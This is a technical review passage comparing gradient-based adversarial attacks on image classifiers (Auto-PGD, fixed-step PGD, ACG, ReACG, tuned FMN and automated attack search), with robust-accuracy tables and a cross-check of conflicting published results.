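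On 14 of the 43 models, including the ties, Auto-PGD and the best PGD version were less than 0.1 percentage points apart, or fewer than ten images in a test set of 10,000. New random starting points could easily reverse such a result. On the other 29 models, Auto-PGD found more adversarial examples on 23 and fewer on six.

The averages depend heavily on a few models. Auto-PGD's average lead under cross-entropy is 0.84 points, and about a quarter of it comes from one CIFAR-10 defence, a ResNet-110 by Mustafa and colleagues. Auto-PGD left this model with 4.48% robust accuracy, while PGD with momentum and a step of $\varepsilon/4$ left it with 13.33%. Plain PGD with a step of $2\varepsilon$ left it with 4.39%, so a tester could have matched Auto-PGD by choosing a longer fixed step.

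The table uses PGD with momentum and a step of $\varepsilon/4$ as the reference because it was most often the best of the six versions. Under cross-entropy, however, the published results for momentum with a step of $2\varepsilon$ have a lower average, 54.70%, which reduces Auto-PGD's lead to 0.70 points.

Croce and Hein also ran the comparison on six models trained for robustness in the L2 norm. Auto-PGD found more adversarial examples than the fixed step on four of them with cross-entropy, five with the margin loss and four with the DLR loss.

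### Loss curves for budgets of 25 to 1,000 iterations

In a separate experiment, Croce and Hein varied the iteration budget. They used the cross-entropy loss to attack 1,000 test images on four models, which were the MNIST and CIFAR-10 models of Mądry and colleagues and the two corresponding TRADES models. For each attack, they plotted the highest average loss and the lowest robust accuracy reached by each iteration.

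The experiment used budgets of 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 iterations for Auto-PGD, and seven fixed step sizes from $2\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon/100$ for PGD with momentum. Auto-PGD needs a new run for each budget because the positions of its checkpoints depend on the budget. A fixed-step run of 1,000 iterations also gives the results for smaller budgets, such as 25 or 400.

At every budget, Auto-PGD reached a higher loss than PGD with momentum did at any step size. Robust accuracy was also lower under Auto-PGD in almost every case. At small budgets, the shortest steps were limited by distance, since 25 steps of $\varepsilon/100$ cover only a quarter of the radius. But 1,000 such steps cover ten times the radius and still ended with a lower loss than Auto-PGD, so limited distance does not explain that gap.

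With larger budgets, Auto-PGD's loss rose more slowly at first and ended higher. A longer run gives up small early improvements to explore more of the allowed set. A run of 1,000 iterations stopped after 50 will therefore usually have reached a lower loss than a run with a budget of 50.

Momentum made little difference to fixed-step PGD on the CIFAR-10 models. On the MNIST models, PGD reached much lower losses without momentum than with it, and robust accuracy was higher.

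### Ordinary adversarially trained models

The next table gives robust accuracy under attacks that use the cross-entropy loss for five models from the 2020 comparison. The last column gives robust accuracy under the full AutoAttack ensemble. The Carmon model is a WideResNet-28-10 that Carmon and colleagues trained in 2019 with additional unlabelled images. Free adversarial training, introduced by Shafahi and colleagues in 2019, reduces the computation needed for adversarial training.

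| Model | PGD, $\varepsilon/10$ | PGD, $\varepsilon/4$ | PGD, $2\varepsilon$ | Auto-PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon, CIFAR-10 | 62.01% | 61.86% | 63.15% | 61.47% | 59.53% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 55.28% | 55.24% | 56.24% | 55.08% | 53.08% |
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.56% | 44.04% |
| Free adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 44.45% | 45.60% | 48.83% | 43.30% | 41.47% |
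| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 31.5% | 31.4% | 34.0% | 30.9% | 27.6% |

On the first three models, the weakest and strongest attacks in the four PGD and Auto-PGD columns differ by 1.2 to 1.9 points. Most of that difference comes from the $2\varepsilon$ step, which is too long for these models. The two shorter steps give accuracies within 0.15 points of each other, and Auto-PGD lowers accuracy by another 0.2 to 0.4 points. A tester who used $\varepsilon/4$ on these models would therefore have missed few adversarial examples by not using Auto-PGD.

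Free adversarial training is an exception. The range on this model is 5.5 points, and accuracy was 1.15 points higher with a step of $\varepsilon/4$ than with a step of $\varepsilon/10$. Adding momentum to the shorter step reduced accuracy to 43.63%, close to Auto-PGD's 43.30%. A step of $\varepsilon/4$ was the best of the three sizes on most models but would have been a poor choice here, while Auto-PGD found a good step size without tuning.

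Momentum also restores most of the attack strength lost when the step is too long. On the Carmon model, adding it to PGD with a step of $2\varepsilon$ reduced accuracy from 63.15% to 61.84%, slightly below the accuracy under plain PGD with a step of $\varepsilon/4$. As the earlier example with one pixel value showed, momentum lets the search settle at intermediate values instead of jumping between the two limits.

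Restarts had an effect of similar size on the Carmon model. One Auto-PGD run of 100 iterations left the model with 61.74% accuracy, and five runs left it with 61.47%. The best fixed-step version, with momentum and $\varepsilon/4$, left 61.79% after five runs, so one Auto-PGD run did slightly better with a fifth of the iterations. On a 2020 model by Rice and colleagues, however, five runs of PGD with momentum did better than one Auto-PGD run, leaving 56.78% compared with 57.00%.

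For some models, the attack's loss matters far more than any of these choices. In 2020, Pang and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-32 with a replacement for the usual cross-entropy loss. Auto-PGD and all six versions of PGD measured its robust accuracy at between 55.91% and 56.22% when they used cross-entropy. With the margin loss, the six PGD versions measured between 44.36% and 45.83%. The cross-entropy results agreed so closely across step sizes that a tester could have trusted them, although they were more than ten percentage points too high.

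### Models with suspected gradient masking

Under cross-entropy, Auto-PGD did clearly worse than a fixed step on only six models. Five are CIFAR-10 defences from 2019 and 2020: feature scattering by Zhang and Wang, adversarial interpolation by Zhang and Xu, sensible adversarial learning by Kim and Wang, and two models from bilateral adversarial training by Wang and Zhang. The best attack on each of them was plain PGD with a step of $2\varepsilon$.

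| Model | PGD, $\varepsilon/10$ | PGD, $\varepsilon/4$ | PGD, $2\varepsilon$ | PGD with momentum, $2\varepsilon$ | Auto-PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% | 61.15% | 62.03% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 71.69% | 71.42% | 62.52% | 68.88% | 69.36% | 36.45% |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 59.16% | 58.24% | 51.29% | 54.17% | 54.80% | 34.22% |
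| Bilateral training, first model | 61.92% | 60.61% | 54.96% | 56.89% | 57.19% | 29.35% |
| Bilateral training, second model | 69.63% | 69.10% | 61.03% | 67.71% | 67.77% | 26.93% |

Increasing the step from $\varepsilon/10$ to $2\varepsilon$ lowered accuracy by 7 to 10 points on these models but raised it on the ordinary ones. Auto-PGD lowered accuracy more than either of the shorter steps did, but left it 2 to 7 points higher than the longest step did.

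Croce and Hein think these defences probably make the loss surface unsuitable for gradient-based optimisation, so the informed random search that very long steps produce works better. The results of Square Attack support this explanation. It uses no gradients, so it should not have had an advantage if the gradients were informative, but it left lower accuracy than a single run of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy on three of the five models. On feature scattering, for example, it left 59.12% against 64.42%.

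Most of Auto-PGD's disadvantage probably comes from its momentum term, which shortens the jumps. Adding momentum to steps of $2\varepsilon$ raised the five models' accuracy under attack by 1.9 to 6.7 points. Also halving the step and returning to the best input raised it by less than 0.9 points more.

Even with the longest step, PGD greatly overestimated these models' robustness. On feature scattering, PGD with a step of $2\varepsilon$ left 57.31% accuracy, while AutoAttack left 36.64%. If very long steps work best, a tester should suspect a problem with the gradients rather than treat those steps as a recommended setting.

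Step size can matter even more with another loss. On the first of the two bilateral training models, plain PGD with the DLR loss left robust accuracy at 61.40% with a step of $\varepsilon/10$, 53.79% with $\varepsilon/4$ and 38.23% with $2\varepsilon$. The range is 23 points, compared with 7 under cross-entropy. Auto-PGD left between 40% and 41%, close to the result for the best fixed step and far below the other two. For a tester who did not know in advance that this model masks its gradients, Auto-PGD with the DLR loss would have been a much safer choice than either of the shorter steps.

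The sixth case in which Auto-PGD did worse than PGD was an MNIST defence by Taghanaki and colleagues. With the cross-entropy loss, all six versions of PGD reduced accuracy to between 20.2% and 20.7%, while Auto-PGD reduced it to 23.83%. This difference had no practical importance, because every version of both attacks reduced accuracy to zero with the DLR loss.

### A challenge from 2025

Doldo and colleagues compared Auto-PGD with fixed-step PGD on seven robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard. They ran AutoAttack's implementation of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss, five random starts and a budget of 500 iterations per image. Fixed-step PGD used a step size of $\varepsilon/4$ and also had a budget of 500 iterations.

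They ran PGD in two ways. In the first, a run stopped as soon as the program detected a cycle. In the second, the attack used the iterations saved by stopping early to restart from a new random point. The table shows the robust accuracy they reported.

| Model | Auto-PGD | PGD, restarts after cycles | PGD, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon, CIFAR-10 | 69.35% | 61.92% | 62.02% |
| XCiT-L12, CIFAR-10 | 70.09% | 58.78% | 59.05% |
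| ResNet-18 with generated training images, CIFAR-10 | 58.38% | 59.34% | 59.61% |
| XCiT-L12, CIFAR-100 | 38.46% | 38.68% | 38.93% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 48.41% | 47.85% | 48.19% |
| Adaptive smoothing with EDM, CIFAR-100 | 56.48% | 45.03% | 45.02% |
| Adaptive smoothing with TRADES, CIFAR-100 | 51.01% | 40.33% | 40.30% |

Both forms of PGD left lower accuracy than Auto-PGD on five of the seven models. On four of those, the gap was between 7 and 12 points, whereas in 2020 Auto-PGD trailed by at most 6.84 points under cross-entropy. Doldo and colleagues conclude that PGD is often the more powerful attack on newer architectures, though they do not claim that it always is. They recommend running PGD first and saving slower attacks for the images the model still classifies correctly.

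They also argue that the 2020 comparison was unfair to PGD. It gave each attack five runs of 100 iterations, and a PGD run that enters a cycle wastes its remaining iterations. An attack that restarts from a new point as soon as it enters a cycle can try more starting points within the same budget.

The argument is sound in principle, but the effect in the paper's results is small. Restarting after a cycle lowered accuracy by at most 0.34 points compared with a single run. On the two adaptive smoothing models, accuracy was 0.01 and 0.03 points higher with restarting. An attack cannot lose successes by continuing after a cycle, so these increases must come from different random starts, and they give an idea of the noise in the table.

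The number of wasted iterations also depends on the model. On images that PGD failed to break, the program ran for a median of 442 iterations before stopping on the Carmon model, so cycles would seldom have affected runs of 100. The median was 40 on the CIFAR-10 version of XCiT-L12, so more than half of a typical 100-iteration run on an unbroken image would have been wasted. A fairer baseline might therefore have changed some of the narrow results from 2020, but it cannot explain gaps of 7 points or more.

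### Checking the Auto-PGD figures

Both papers test the Carmon model at a radius of 8/255 and report the same clean accuracy of 89.69%, so each attack can be checked separately.

| Attack on the Carmon model, cross-entropy | 2020 comparison | 2025 comparison |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with a step of $\varepsilon/4$ | 61.86% (five runs of 100) | 62.02% (one run of 500) |
| Auto-PGD, five starts | 61.47% | 69.35% |
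| Auto-PGD, one run of 100 | 61.74% | not reported |

The 2020 and 2025 PGD results differ by only 0.16 points, and the 2025 result with restarts after cycles, 61.92%, is closer still. But the 2025 Auto-PGD figure is 7.88 points higher than the 2020 figure, even though both are for cross-entropy, five starts and 500 iterations per image. The problem was therefore in one of the two Auto-PGD runs, not in the model, the images or the PGD attack.

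The accuracy is unlikely to be a typing error, because it matches another figure that Doldo and colleagues report. They list 3,467,500 iterations that Auto-PGD spent on images it failed to break for this model. At 500 iterations per image, that is 6,935 images, or exactly 69.35% of the 10,000 test images. Missing restarts would not explain the gap either, because a single run in 2020 lowered the accuracy to 61.74%.

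A second conflict concerns the CIFAR-10 version of XCiT-L12. In the 2025 ablation described earlier, Melis and colleagues ran Auto-PGD with cross-entropy on an adversarially trained XCiT-L12 and reported a 40.0% success rate, which leaves at most 60.0% robust accuracy. Doldo and colleagues reported 70.09%. Melis and colleagues tested only 1,000 images, but the sampling error on that many images is about 1.5 points, too small to explain the ten-point gap. If both groups used the same trained network, Doldo and colleagues' Auto-PGD figure for this model is also too high.

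On the third model, however, Auto-PGD seems to have worked normally in the 2025 comparison. Doldo and colleagues measured 48.41% accuracy under attack on this CIFAR-100 WideResNet-70-16. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) attacked a model with the same architecture, origin and clean accuracy (75.22%). One 100-iteration run of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced its accuracy to 48.12%, close to the earlier figure but slightly lower, even though Doldo and colleagues used extra starts.

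The two papers disagree, however, on how much the choice of loss matters. Doldo and colleagues reported only cross-entropy because they had seen marginal differences between it and the DLR loss. Al-Najjar and Jelasity found that switching Auto-PGD to the DLR loss lowered accuracy on the WideResNet-70-16 by 4.2 points, from 48.12% to 43.92%.

Neither the proceedings page nor the conference page for the 2025 paper links to code or a correction, so the large gaps remain unexplained. The pattern suggests a fault in some of the Auto-PGD runs rather than a general weakness of the method. Auto-PGD was 11 points behind PGD on XCiT-L12 for CIFAR-10, but slightly ahead on the CIFAR-100 version of the same architecture. Auto-PGD could still have genuinely failed on the two adaptive smoothing models, since neither cross-check covers them.

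Auto-PGD did better than PGD with restarts on two of the three models without a large gap, by 0.96 points on the ResNet-18 and 0.22 points on the CIFAR-100 version of XCiT-L12. It did worse by 0.56 points on the WideResNet-70-16. These differences are similar in size to those in the 2020 results for ordinary adversarially trained models.

### What newer comparisons add

Other recent work suggests that the choice of loss matters more than the step-size rule on current CIFAR models. Al-Najjar and Jelasity kept Auto-PGD's step-size rule fixed and changed only the loss on six WideResNets trained for L-infinity robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny ImageNet. Replacing cross-entropy with the untargeted DLR loss lowered accuracy by 1.9 to 4.9 points, and replacing it with the targeted DLR loss, which takes several runs per image, lowered accuracy by 2.8 to 6.2 points. By comparison, Auto-PGD's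 lead over a well-chosen fixed step on ordinary models in 2020 was usually below half a point.

An attack can be strong without Auto-PGD's adaptive step-size rule. Antoniou and colleagues reported four attacks on the Carmon model that follow preset step-size schedules, each with a single run of 100 iterations. These attacks left the model with a robust accuracy between 59.67% and 59.71%, close to the 59.53% that the whole AutoAttack ensemble left. Auto-PGD with the untargeted DLR loss and five restarts left 60.64%. The preset attacks use different losses, so these results do not show that a preset schedule is better than adaptive halving. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) also uses a preset schedule. Its attack has two stages, each of which starts with a step of $2\varepsilon$ and shortens it along a cosine curve.

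There is less evidence for ImageNet. Doldo and colleagues left it out of their Auto-PGD comparison because fixed-step PGD had already come within one point of the published AutoAttack score on all but one of their five ImageNet models. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports larger gaps at the same radius of 4/255. On 11 ImageNet models from RobustBench, accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 points higher under 100 steps of PGD than under AutoAttack on the same 1,000 images. The gap was 2.9 points for XCiT-S12, which also appears in Doldo and colleagues' 2025 paper.

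AutoAttack differs from PGD in its losses and number of runs as well as its step sizes, so these gaps do not measure the benefit of Auto-PGD's step-size rule. But they weaken the case for skipping the comparison on ImageNet. The only direct test there used the ResNet-50 from 2020, and Auto-PGD was ahead of the best PGD version by 0.5 points, or five images out of 1,000.

The choice between the two attacks may matter less to a tester who only wants to rank models. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) ranked 42 image encoders with a margin-based measure of how they respond to attack, first using PGD and then Auto-PGD. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.980, where 1 means an identical order. Models with similar scores can still switch places even when the correlation across a varied group is high, and the correlation does not show whether either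 attack's accuracy figures are close to the true values.

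## Attacks that tune the direction or the schedule further

Auto-PGD adjusts its step size during a run, but each step still follows the sign of the current gradient. Later attacks change that direction, move the checkpoints, or use a loss, optimiser and schedule selected for each model. On adversarially trained models, these changes usually lower robust accuracy by less than one percentage point compared with Auto-PGD. The reduction can be much larger on unusual defences.

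### Auto Conjugate Gradient

*Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (Yamamura, Sato and colleagues, 2022) introduced Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG). ACG keeps Auto-PGD's first step of $2\varepsilon$, its checkpoints and its tests for halving the step, but drops the momentum term and takes its direction from the conjugate gradient method, a classical algorithm for linear equations and quadratic problems.

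Let $g_k$ be the gradient of the loss at the input $x_k$, and let $y_{k-1} = g_{k-1} - g_k$ be the latest change in the gradient, with its sign reversed. ACG computes

$$\beta_k = -\frac{\langle g_k, y_{k-1}\rangle}{\langle s_{k-1}, y_{k-1}\rangle}, \qquad s_k = g_k + \beta_k s_{k-1}, \qquad x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + \eta_k\,\mathrm{sign}(s_k)\big).$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. The first direction $s_0$ is the gradient. ACG sets $\beta_k$ to zero if the denominator is zero.

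This coefficient makes the new direction $s_k$ orthogonal to $y_{k-1}$. On a quadratic loss, moving along $s_k$ then does not change the slope along the previous step, so the new step does not undo the previous step's progress. The sign function and the projection break this guarantee, so the formula is only a heuristic in ACG.

On the ridge used earlier to illustrate momentum, sign steps of 0.4 alternate forever between (−0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, −0.2), where the gradients are (0.5, −0.3) and (−0.3, 0.5). After its first step, ACG has $y = (0.8, -0.8)$ and $\beta = 0.64/0.64 = 1$. The new direction is (0.2, 0.2), which points along the ridge, and the search reaches the maximum at (1, 1) on its sixth iteration. Momentum escaped the same cycle only with a large enough decay factor, whereas ACG calculates its coefficient from the gradients.

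The coefficient can also be negative, and ACG then subtracts part of the previous direction. Many conjugate gradient programs replace negative coefficients with zero, partly because convergence proofs often assume non-negative values. Yamamura and colleagues tried this replacement on three CIFAR-10 models, where it set the coefficient to zero in 30% to 41% of iterations. The table gives success rates after five runs of 100 iterations.

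| Model | Auto-PGD | ACG without negative $\beta$ | ACG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon, WideResNet-28-10 | 39.59% | 39.51% | 40.03% |
| Rebuffi, PreActResNet-18 | 42.91% | 42.88% | 43.15% |
| Ding, WideResNet-28-4 | 49.67% | 50.68% | 55.77% |

Without negative coefficients, ACG lost its whole advantage on two models and most of it on the third.

### ACG and Auto-PGD at equal budgets

The main comparison covers 64 robust models: 42 on CIFAR-10, 17 on CIFAR-100 and five on ImageNet. Both attacks used the margin loss and five runs of 100 iterations. ACG had a higher success rate on 63 models. The exception was a CIFAR-100 WideResNet-34-10, where its success rate was 68.52%, compared with 68.74% for the other attack. With the DLR loss, ACG had a higher success rate on all 64 models.

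The median gain under the margin loss was about 0.4 percentage points, and only six models had gains above one point. The largest gain was 6.10 points, on the Ding model, and the next largest was 1.18. The extra calculation adds almost no running time. On the Ding model, five runs took 21 minutes 16 seconds with ACG and 22 minutes 6 seconds with Auto-PGD. A single ACG run also matched or beat five Auto-PGD runs on 49 of the 64 models, with a fifth of the gradient steps.

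On the Carmon model, five ACG runs left 59.97% robust accuracy, compared with 60.41% for Auto-PGD and 59.53% for the full AutoAttack ensemble. The single-run attacks with preset schedules that Antoniou and colleagues reported did slightly better than the five ACG runs on this model.

### Why ACG explores more widely

Yamamura and colleagues found that projection removed more of Auto-PGD's movement than of ACG's, and that Auto-PGD's successive inputs were closer together. In ACG, the previous direction can reverse a pixel value's step even if the sign of its gradient stays the same, which can move the value away from its limit.

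ACG's wider search also reaches other wrong labels. The margin loss always works towards the wrong label with the highest logit. On CIFAR-10, that label changed at least once during the run for 42.47% of images under ACG, but only 1.36% under Auto-PGD. For 96.14% of the images on which only ACG succeeded, the two attacks were working towards different wrong labels when they finished. Targeted Auto-PGD gets similar variety by making a separate run for each label, which takes several times as much computation.

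The conjugate direction matters most while the steps are long. On the Ding model, an attack that used the conjugate direction only at the initial step size of $2\varepsilon$, and the ordinary gradient afterwards, succeeded on 55.77% of images, the same as ACG. An attack that used them in the opposite order succeeded on 50.85%.

Yamamura and colleagues defined a Diversity Index to measure how widely an attack searches. The index is higher when the attack's last ten inputs are less tightly clustered. ACG scored higher than Auto-PGD, especially early in the run, but ACG's score was unusually low on the one model where Auto-PGD outperformed it.

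ACG also benefited more than Auto-PGD from long runs. In runs of 1,000 iterations, ACG's highest loss was still rising at the end, while Auto-PGD's had nearly levelled off. One ACG run of 500 iterations fooled the model on almost the same share of images as five runs of 100, so the variety in its search does not depend on random starts.

### ReACG: a smaller coefficient and later checkpoints

*Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Yamamura, Oe and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average magnitude of ACG's coefficient was below 10 in some iterations and around 500 in others. When the coefficient is very large, the current gradient hardly affects $s_k$, and nearly every pixel value repeats its last step or, if the coefficient is negative, reverses it.

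The Rescaling-ACG (ReACG) attack checks whether $|\beta_k|$ exceeds the average of $|g_{k,i}/s_{k-1,i}|$ over all pixel values $i$. If so, it recalculates the coefficient from gradients scaled to Euclidean length 1, and uses the new value if it is smaller in magnitude. When the last two gradients have the same length $G$, the new coefficient is $\beta_k/G$, so the correction has no effect if $G$ is below 1. The correction therefore depends on the scale of the classifier's logits.

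ReACG also moves the checkpoints. Optuna, an automatic search program, tuned the three constants in Auto-PGD's checkpoint formula on five CIFAR-10 models, with 100 trials per model. The first interval grew from 22% to 43% of the budget, so the attack keeps its initial step size of $2\varepsilon$ for about twice as long. In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at 43, 62, 70, 78, 86 and 94. This fits the earlier finding that the conjugate direction helps most while the steps are large.

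Yamamura and colleagues do not describe using separate images for this search. However, they did not retune the constants for the 30 models in their main comparison, and they used none of the CIFAR-100 or ImageNet images in the search.

Each attack in that comparison ran once for 100 iterations, starting from the original image. ReACG produced the lowest robust accuracy on 25 models with the margin loss and on 28 with the DLR loss. On average, robust accuracy was 0.12 percentage points lower under ReACG than under ACG with the margin loss, and 0.22 points lower with the DLR loss. The gap was larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

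An ablation on nine of the models separates the two changes. The table gives the average robust accuracy over those nine.

| Attack | Margin loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD | 57.52% | 57.68% |
| ACG | 57.23% | 57.26% |
| ACG with rescaled $\beta$ | 57.20% | 57.15% |
| ACG with new checkpoints | 57.21% | 57.16% |
| ReACG (both changes) | 57.19% | 57.03% |

Most of the improvement over Auto-PGD came from the conjugate direction. Rescaling and new checkpoints helped by similar amounts, and their effects were additive with the DLR loss.

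ReACG's advantage over ACG also depends on the iteration budget. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ReACG typically left lower accuracy than ACG in runs of up to about 200 iterations, but higher accuracy in runs of 400 and 1,000. On ImageNet, it left lower accuracy at every budget from 50 to 1,000. ReACG's new checkpoints may come too late in long CIFAR runs. With 1,000 iterations, ReACG cannot reduce its initial step size before iteration 430, compared with 220 for ACG. The same delay did no visible harm on ImageNet, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

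Auto-PGD beat both conjugate gradient attacks on some models that use adaptive smoothing, a defence that combines two classifiers. In the 2025 comparison by Doldo and colleagues, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left two CIFAR-100 models of this kind with 56.48% and 51.01% robust accuracy. Yamamura and colleagues used Auto-PGD with the margin loss on what appear to be the same two models and measured 40.70% and 37.47%. The different losses may account for part of the gap, but Auto-PGD's step-size rule clearly can work on these models.

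### Choosing the loss, optimiser and schedule for each model

ACG and ReACG apply the same constants to every model. Hyperparameter optimisation instead runs an attack many times on the model under test and keeps the settings that work best. Researchers at the University of Cagliari applied it to the Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN), which looks for the smallest successful perturbation of each image by shrinking the radius when the perturbed image is misclassified and enlarging it otherwise. Because FMN estimates this minimum for each image, one run gives robust accuracy at every radius.

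Floris, Mura and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization*, searched over two losses, variants of two optimisers, four step schedules, and numerical settings such as the initial step size. They tuned on 100 CIFAR-10 images and tested the chosen attacks on 1,000 separate images. During tuning, the loss mattered far more than the schedule. Average robust accuracy over nine models was between 64% and 68% with the margin loss, and between 83% and 96% with cross-entropy.

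The extended version, *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024), uses the sign of the gradient instead of scaling the gradient to Euclidean length 1, and adds the DLR loss. Cross-entropy then appeared among the three best configurations for two of the nine CIFAR-10 models, so its poor results in 2023 may be partly due to the earlier step rule.

The new search had 12 configurations, each a combination of loss, optimiser and schedule. For each one, Bayesian optimisation ran 32 trials to find the settings that gave the smallest median perturbation. It fitted a statistical model to the results so far and used it to pick the next settings to try. Momentum could range from 0 to 0.9, and the initial step size from 8/255 to 10. Five of the 27 step sizes selected for the CIFAR-10 models equal the lower limit of 8/255, so smaller values might have done better.

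Tuning one configuration took about 263 seconds, compared with 7.5 seconds for a single attack on 128 images. At that rate, tuning all 12 configurations takes about 53 minutes per model. Each trial used 200 steps on 128 images, so the search takes 9.8 million gradient steps in total, nearly as many as ten Auto-PGD runs of 100 iterations on the full CIFAR-10 test set.

Mura and colleagues tuned FMN on 4,096 CIFAR-10 images and tested it on a separate 1,000. The top-ranked configuration lowered robust accuracy by 1.9 to 3.9 percentage points more than FMN's default settings on the nine models. Compared with the better of two Auto-PGD versions, one using cross-entropy loss and the other DLR loss, it was stronger on four models, tied on one and weaker on four. Mura and colleagues count seven wins because they use the final test images to pick the best of three tuned configurations for each model.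 On three ImageNet models, the top-ranked configuration alone beat Auto-PGD by 0.5 to 1.1 points.

The combination of plain gradient steps, a cosine schedule and the DLR loss ranked first on six of the nine CIFAR-10 models and in the top three on all nine. Its initial step on those six models was between 1.7 and 9.5 times the test radius of 8/255. Tuning thus often led to a design close to Auto-PGD's, in which the step size starts very large and shrinks during the run.

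### Searching over whole attacks

*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) searched a much larger space of attacks. Its tool, Adaptive AutoAttack, chooses among eight attacks, including PGD, Auto-PGD, FAB and Square Attack, and sets each one's parameters. It also chooses the loss, whether to target particular labels, and whether to average gradients over random transformations. It can remove a layer that blocks gradients or replace that layer's gradient with an approximation.

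The tool first looks for useful changes to the network, then builds a sequence of attacks one at a time. To choose each attack, it tries 64 candidates on 100 images that the earlier attacks failed to break. It keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats until one candidate remains. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at a radius of about 8/255, with times in minutes.

| Defence | Accuracy, AutoAttack | Accuracy, tuned attack | Time, AutoAttack | Time, tuned attack | Time, search |
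|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon, adversarially trained | 59.53% | 59.51% | 638 | 282 | 575 |
| Wu, adversarially trained | 60.04% | 60.01% | 706 | 255 | 690 |
| Wu, with random rotation | 49.53% | 41.99% | 255 | 462 | 900 |
| Feature scattering | 36.74% | 37.11% | 381 | 302 | 726 |
| Stutz, with a detector, three attacks | 77.64% | 39.54% | 101 | 108 | 296 |
| Stutz, with a detector, eight attacks | 77.64% | 26.87% | 101 | 205 | 659 |

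The tool lowered robust accuracy by 3.0 to 50.8 percentage points on 10 of 24 defences. On the five top models from RobustBench, all based on adversarial training, it lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.08 points, and every attack it selected was a variation of Auto-PGD. Those attacks ran 1.6 to 3.6 times faster than AutoAttack, but the search and attack together took longer than AutoAttack on all five models.

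The large gains came from different losses, different kinds of attack and changes to the network that restored useful gradients, not from better step sizes. On one group of defences, tuning the parameters of four common attacks made them 5.5% stronger on average than the best of the four at its default settings.

In their main text, Yao and colleagues do not mention using held-out images for the final score. If the tool chose its settings on the same images, the measured accuracy is still a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, but the comparison with a fixed attack is less fair because the tuned attack has had many more attempts at those images.

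### Comparing attacks at equal query cost

Attacks with the same iteration count can require different amounts of computation, because some use several gradients per iteration or run extra restarts. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) therefore limited every attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks at default settings and scored how close each came to the smallest perturbation any of them found. A score of 100% means that an implementation matched the best result on every image and model.

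In the L-infinity norm on CIFAR-10, targeted and untargeted Auto-PGD scored 97.6% and 97.5%. The Basic Iterative Method, which uses a fixed step, came third with 94.6%. On ImageNet, targeted Auto-PGD ranked first with 99.2%, but the Basic Iterative Method (98%) scored higher than untargeted Auto-PGD (97%). No fixed-step attack ranked first in any norm. These scores cover a range of radii and include undefended models, so they do not predict the gap between the attacks at 8/255 on a robust model.

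The choice of software often mattered more than the choice of attack. On ImageNet, Auto-PGD scored 97% in the library AdvLib but 39.1% in its original code. Cinà and colleagues point out that AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default, while the original uses cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10 in the L1 norm, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in the original code but about 26% in the library ART. ART made five random starts instead of one and used up its passes before it could test smaller radii.

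### Fixed constants or tuning for each model

Fixed constants let readers compare a new model with published ones, because every model is tested with the same attack. Even modest changes to the test can matter when the gains described here are so small. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes tests with 40 Auto-PGD iterations instead of 100, a quarter of the CIFAR test images and no FAB. Its accuracy figures were about 0.5 percentage points above those on the RobustBench leaderboard, a larger difference than ACG's median gain over Auto-PGD. The paper's models can still be compared with one another because they were all given the same shortened test.

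Tuning the attack for each model can give a tighter bound, but the result also depends on how thoroughly the tester searched. If one group runs 32 trials and another runs 500, the first group's model may look more robust only because its attack was weaker. Researchers who test their own defence also have little incentive to keep searching once it looks robust. A fair ranking would need the same search space and budget for every model, so the search would become another fixed protocol.

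Many testers still use default settings. Habibi and colleagues, for example, relied on RobustBench in 2026. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a tool that screens models for signs of gradient masking and then runs PGD and Auto-PGD at their defaults. A tester could reserve tuning for models that show these signs, since the search by Yao and colleagues helped most against unusual defences and barely helped against adversarially trained models.

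Testers can also publish the standard result next to the tuned one to allow comparison with earlier papers. Counting an image as broken if either attack succeeds gives a tighter bound on robust accuracy. This can help even when the newer attack is weaker overall. On the adaptive smoothing models where Auto-PGD did better, ReACG still broke some images that Auto-PGD had missed.

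## Setting the number of iterations and restarts

The tester has to set the iteration budget for every attack described so far, including Auto-PGD. If the program keeps every success it finds, extra iterations can lower the measured accuracy but never raise it, so the tester has to decide when to stop. Accuracy settles within about 100 steps on many adversarially trained models, but on models with distorted loss surfaces it can keep falling up to 1,000 steps, and then fall again when the tester adds restarts.

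### How accuracy falls as steps are added

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, recorded accuracy after each step of a seven-step PGD attack on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model at a radius of 8/255.

| Step | Robust accuracy | Change | Pixel values at a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.51% | | 31.7% |
| 2 | 52.80% | −12.71 | 52.5% |
| 3 | 46.74% | −6.06 | 74.5% |
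| 4 | 44.89% | −1.85 | 78.1% |
| 5 | 43.84% | −1.05 | 83.2% |
| 6 | 43.43% | −0.41 | 85.0% |
| 7 | 43.19% | −0.24 | 86.9% |

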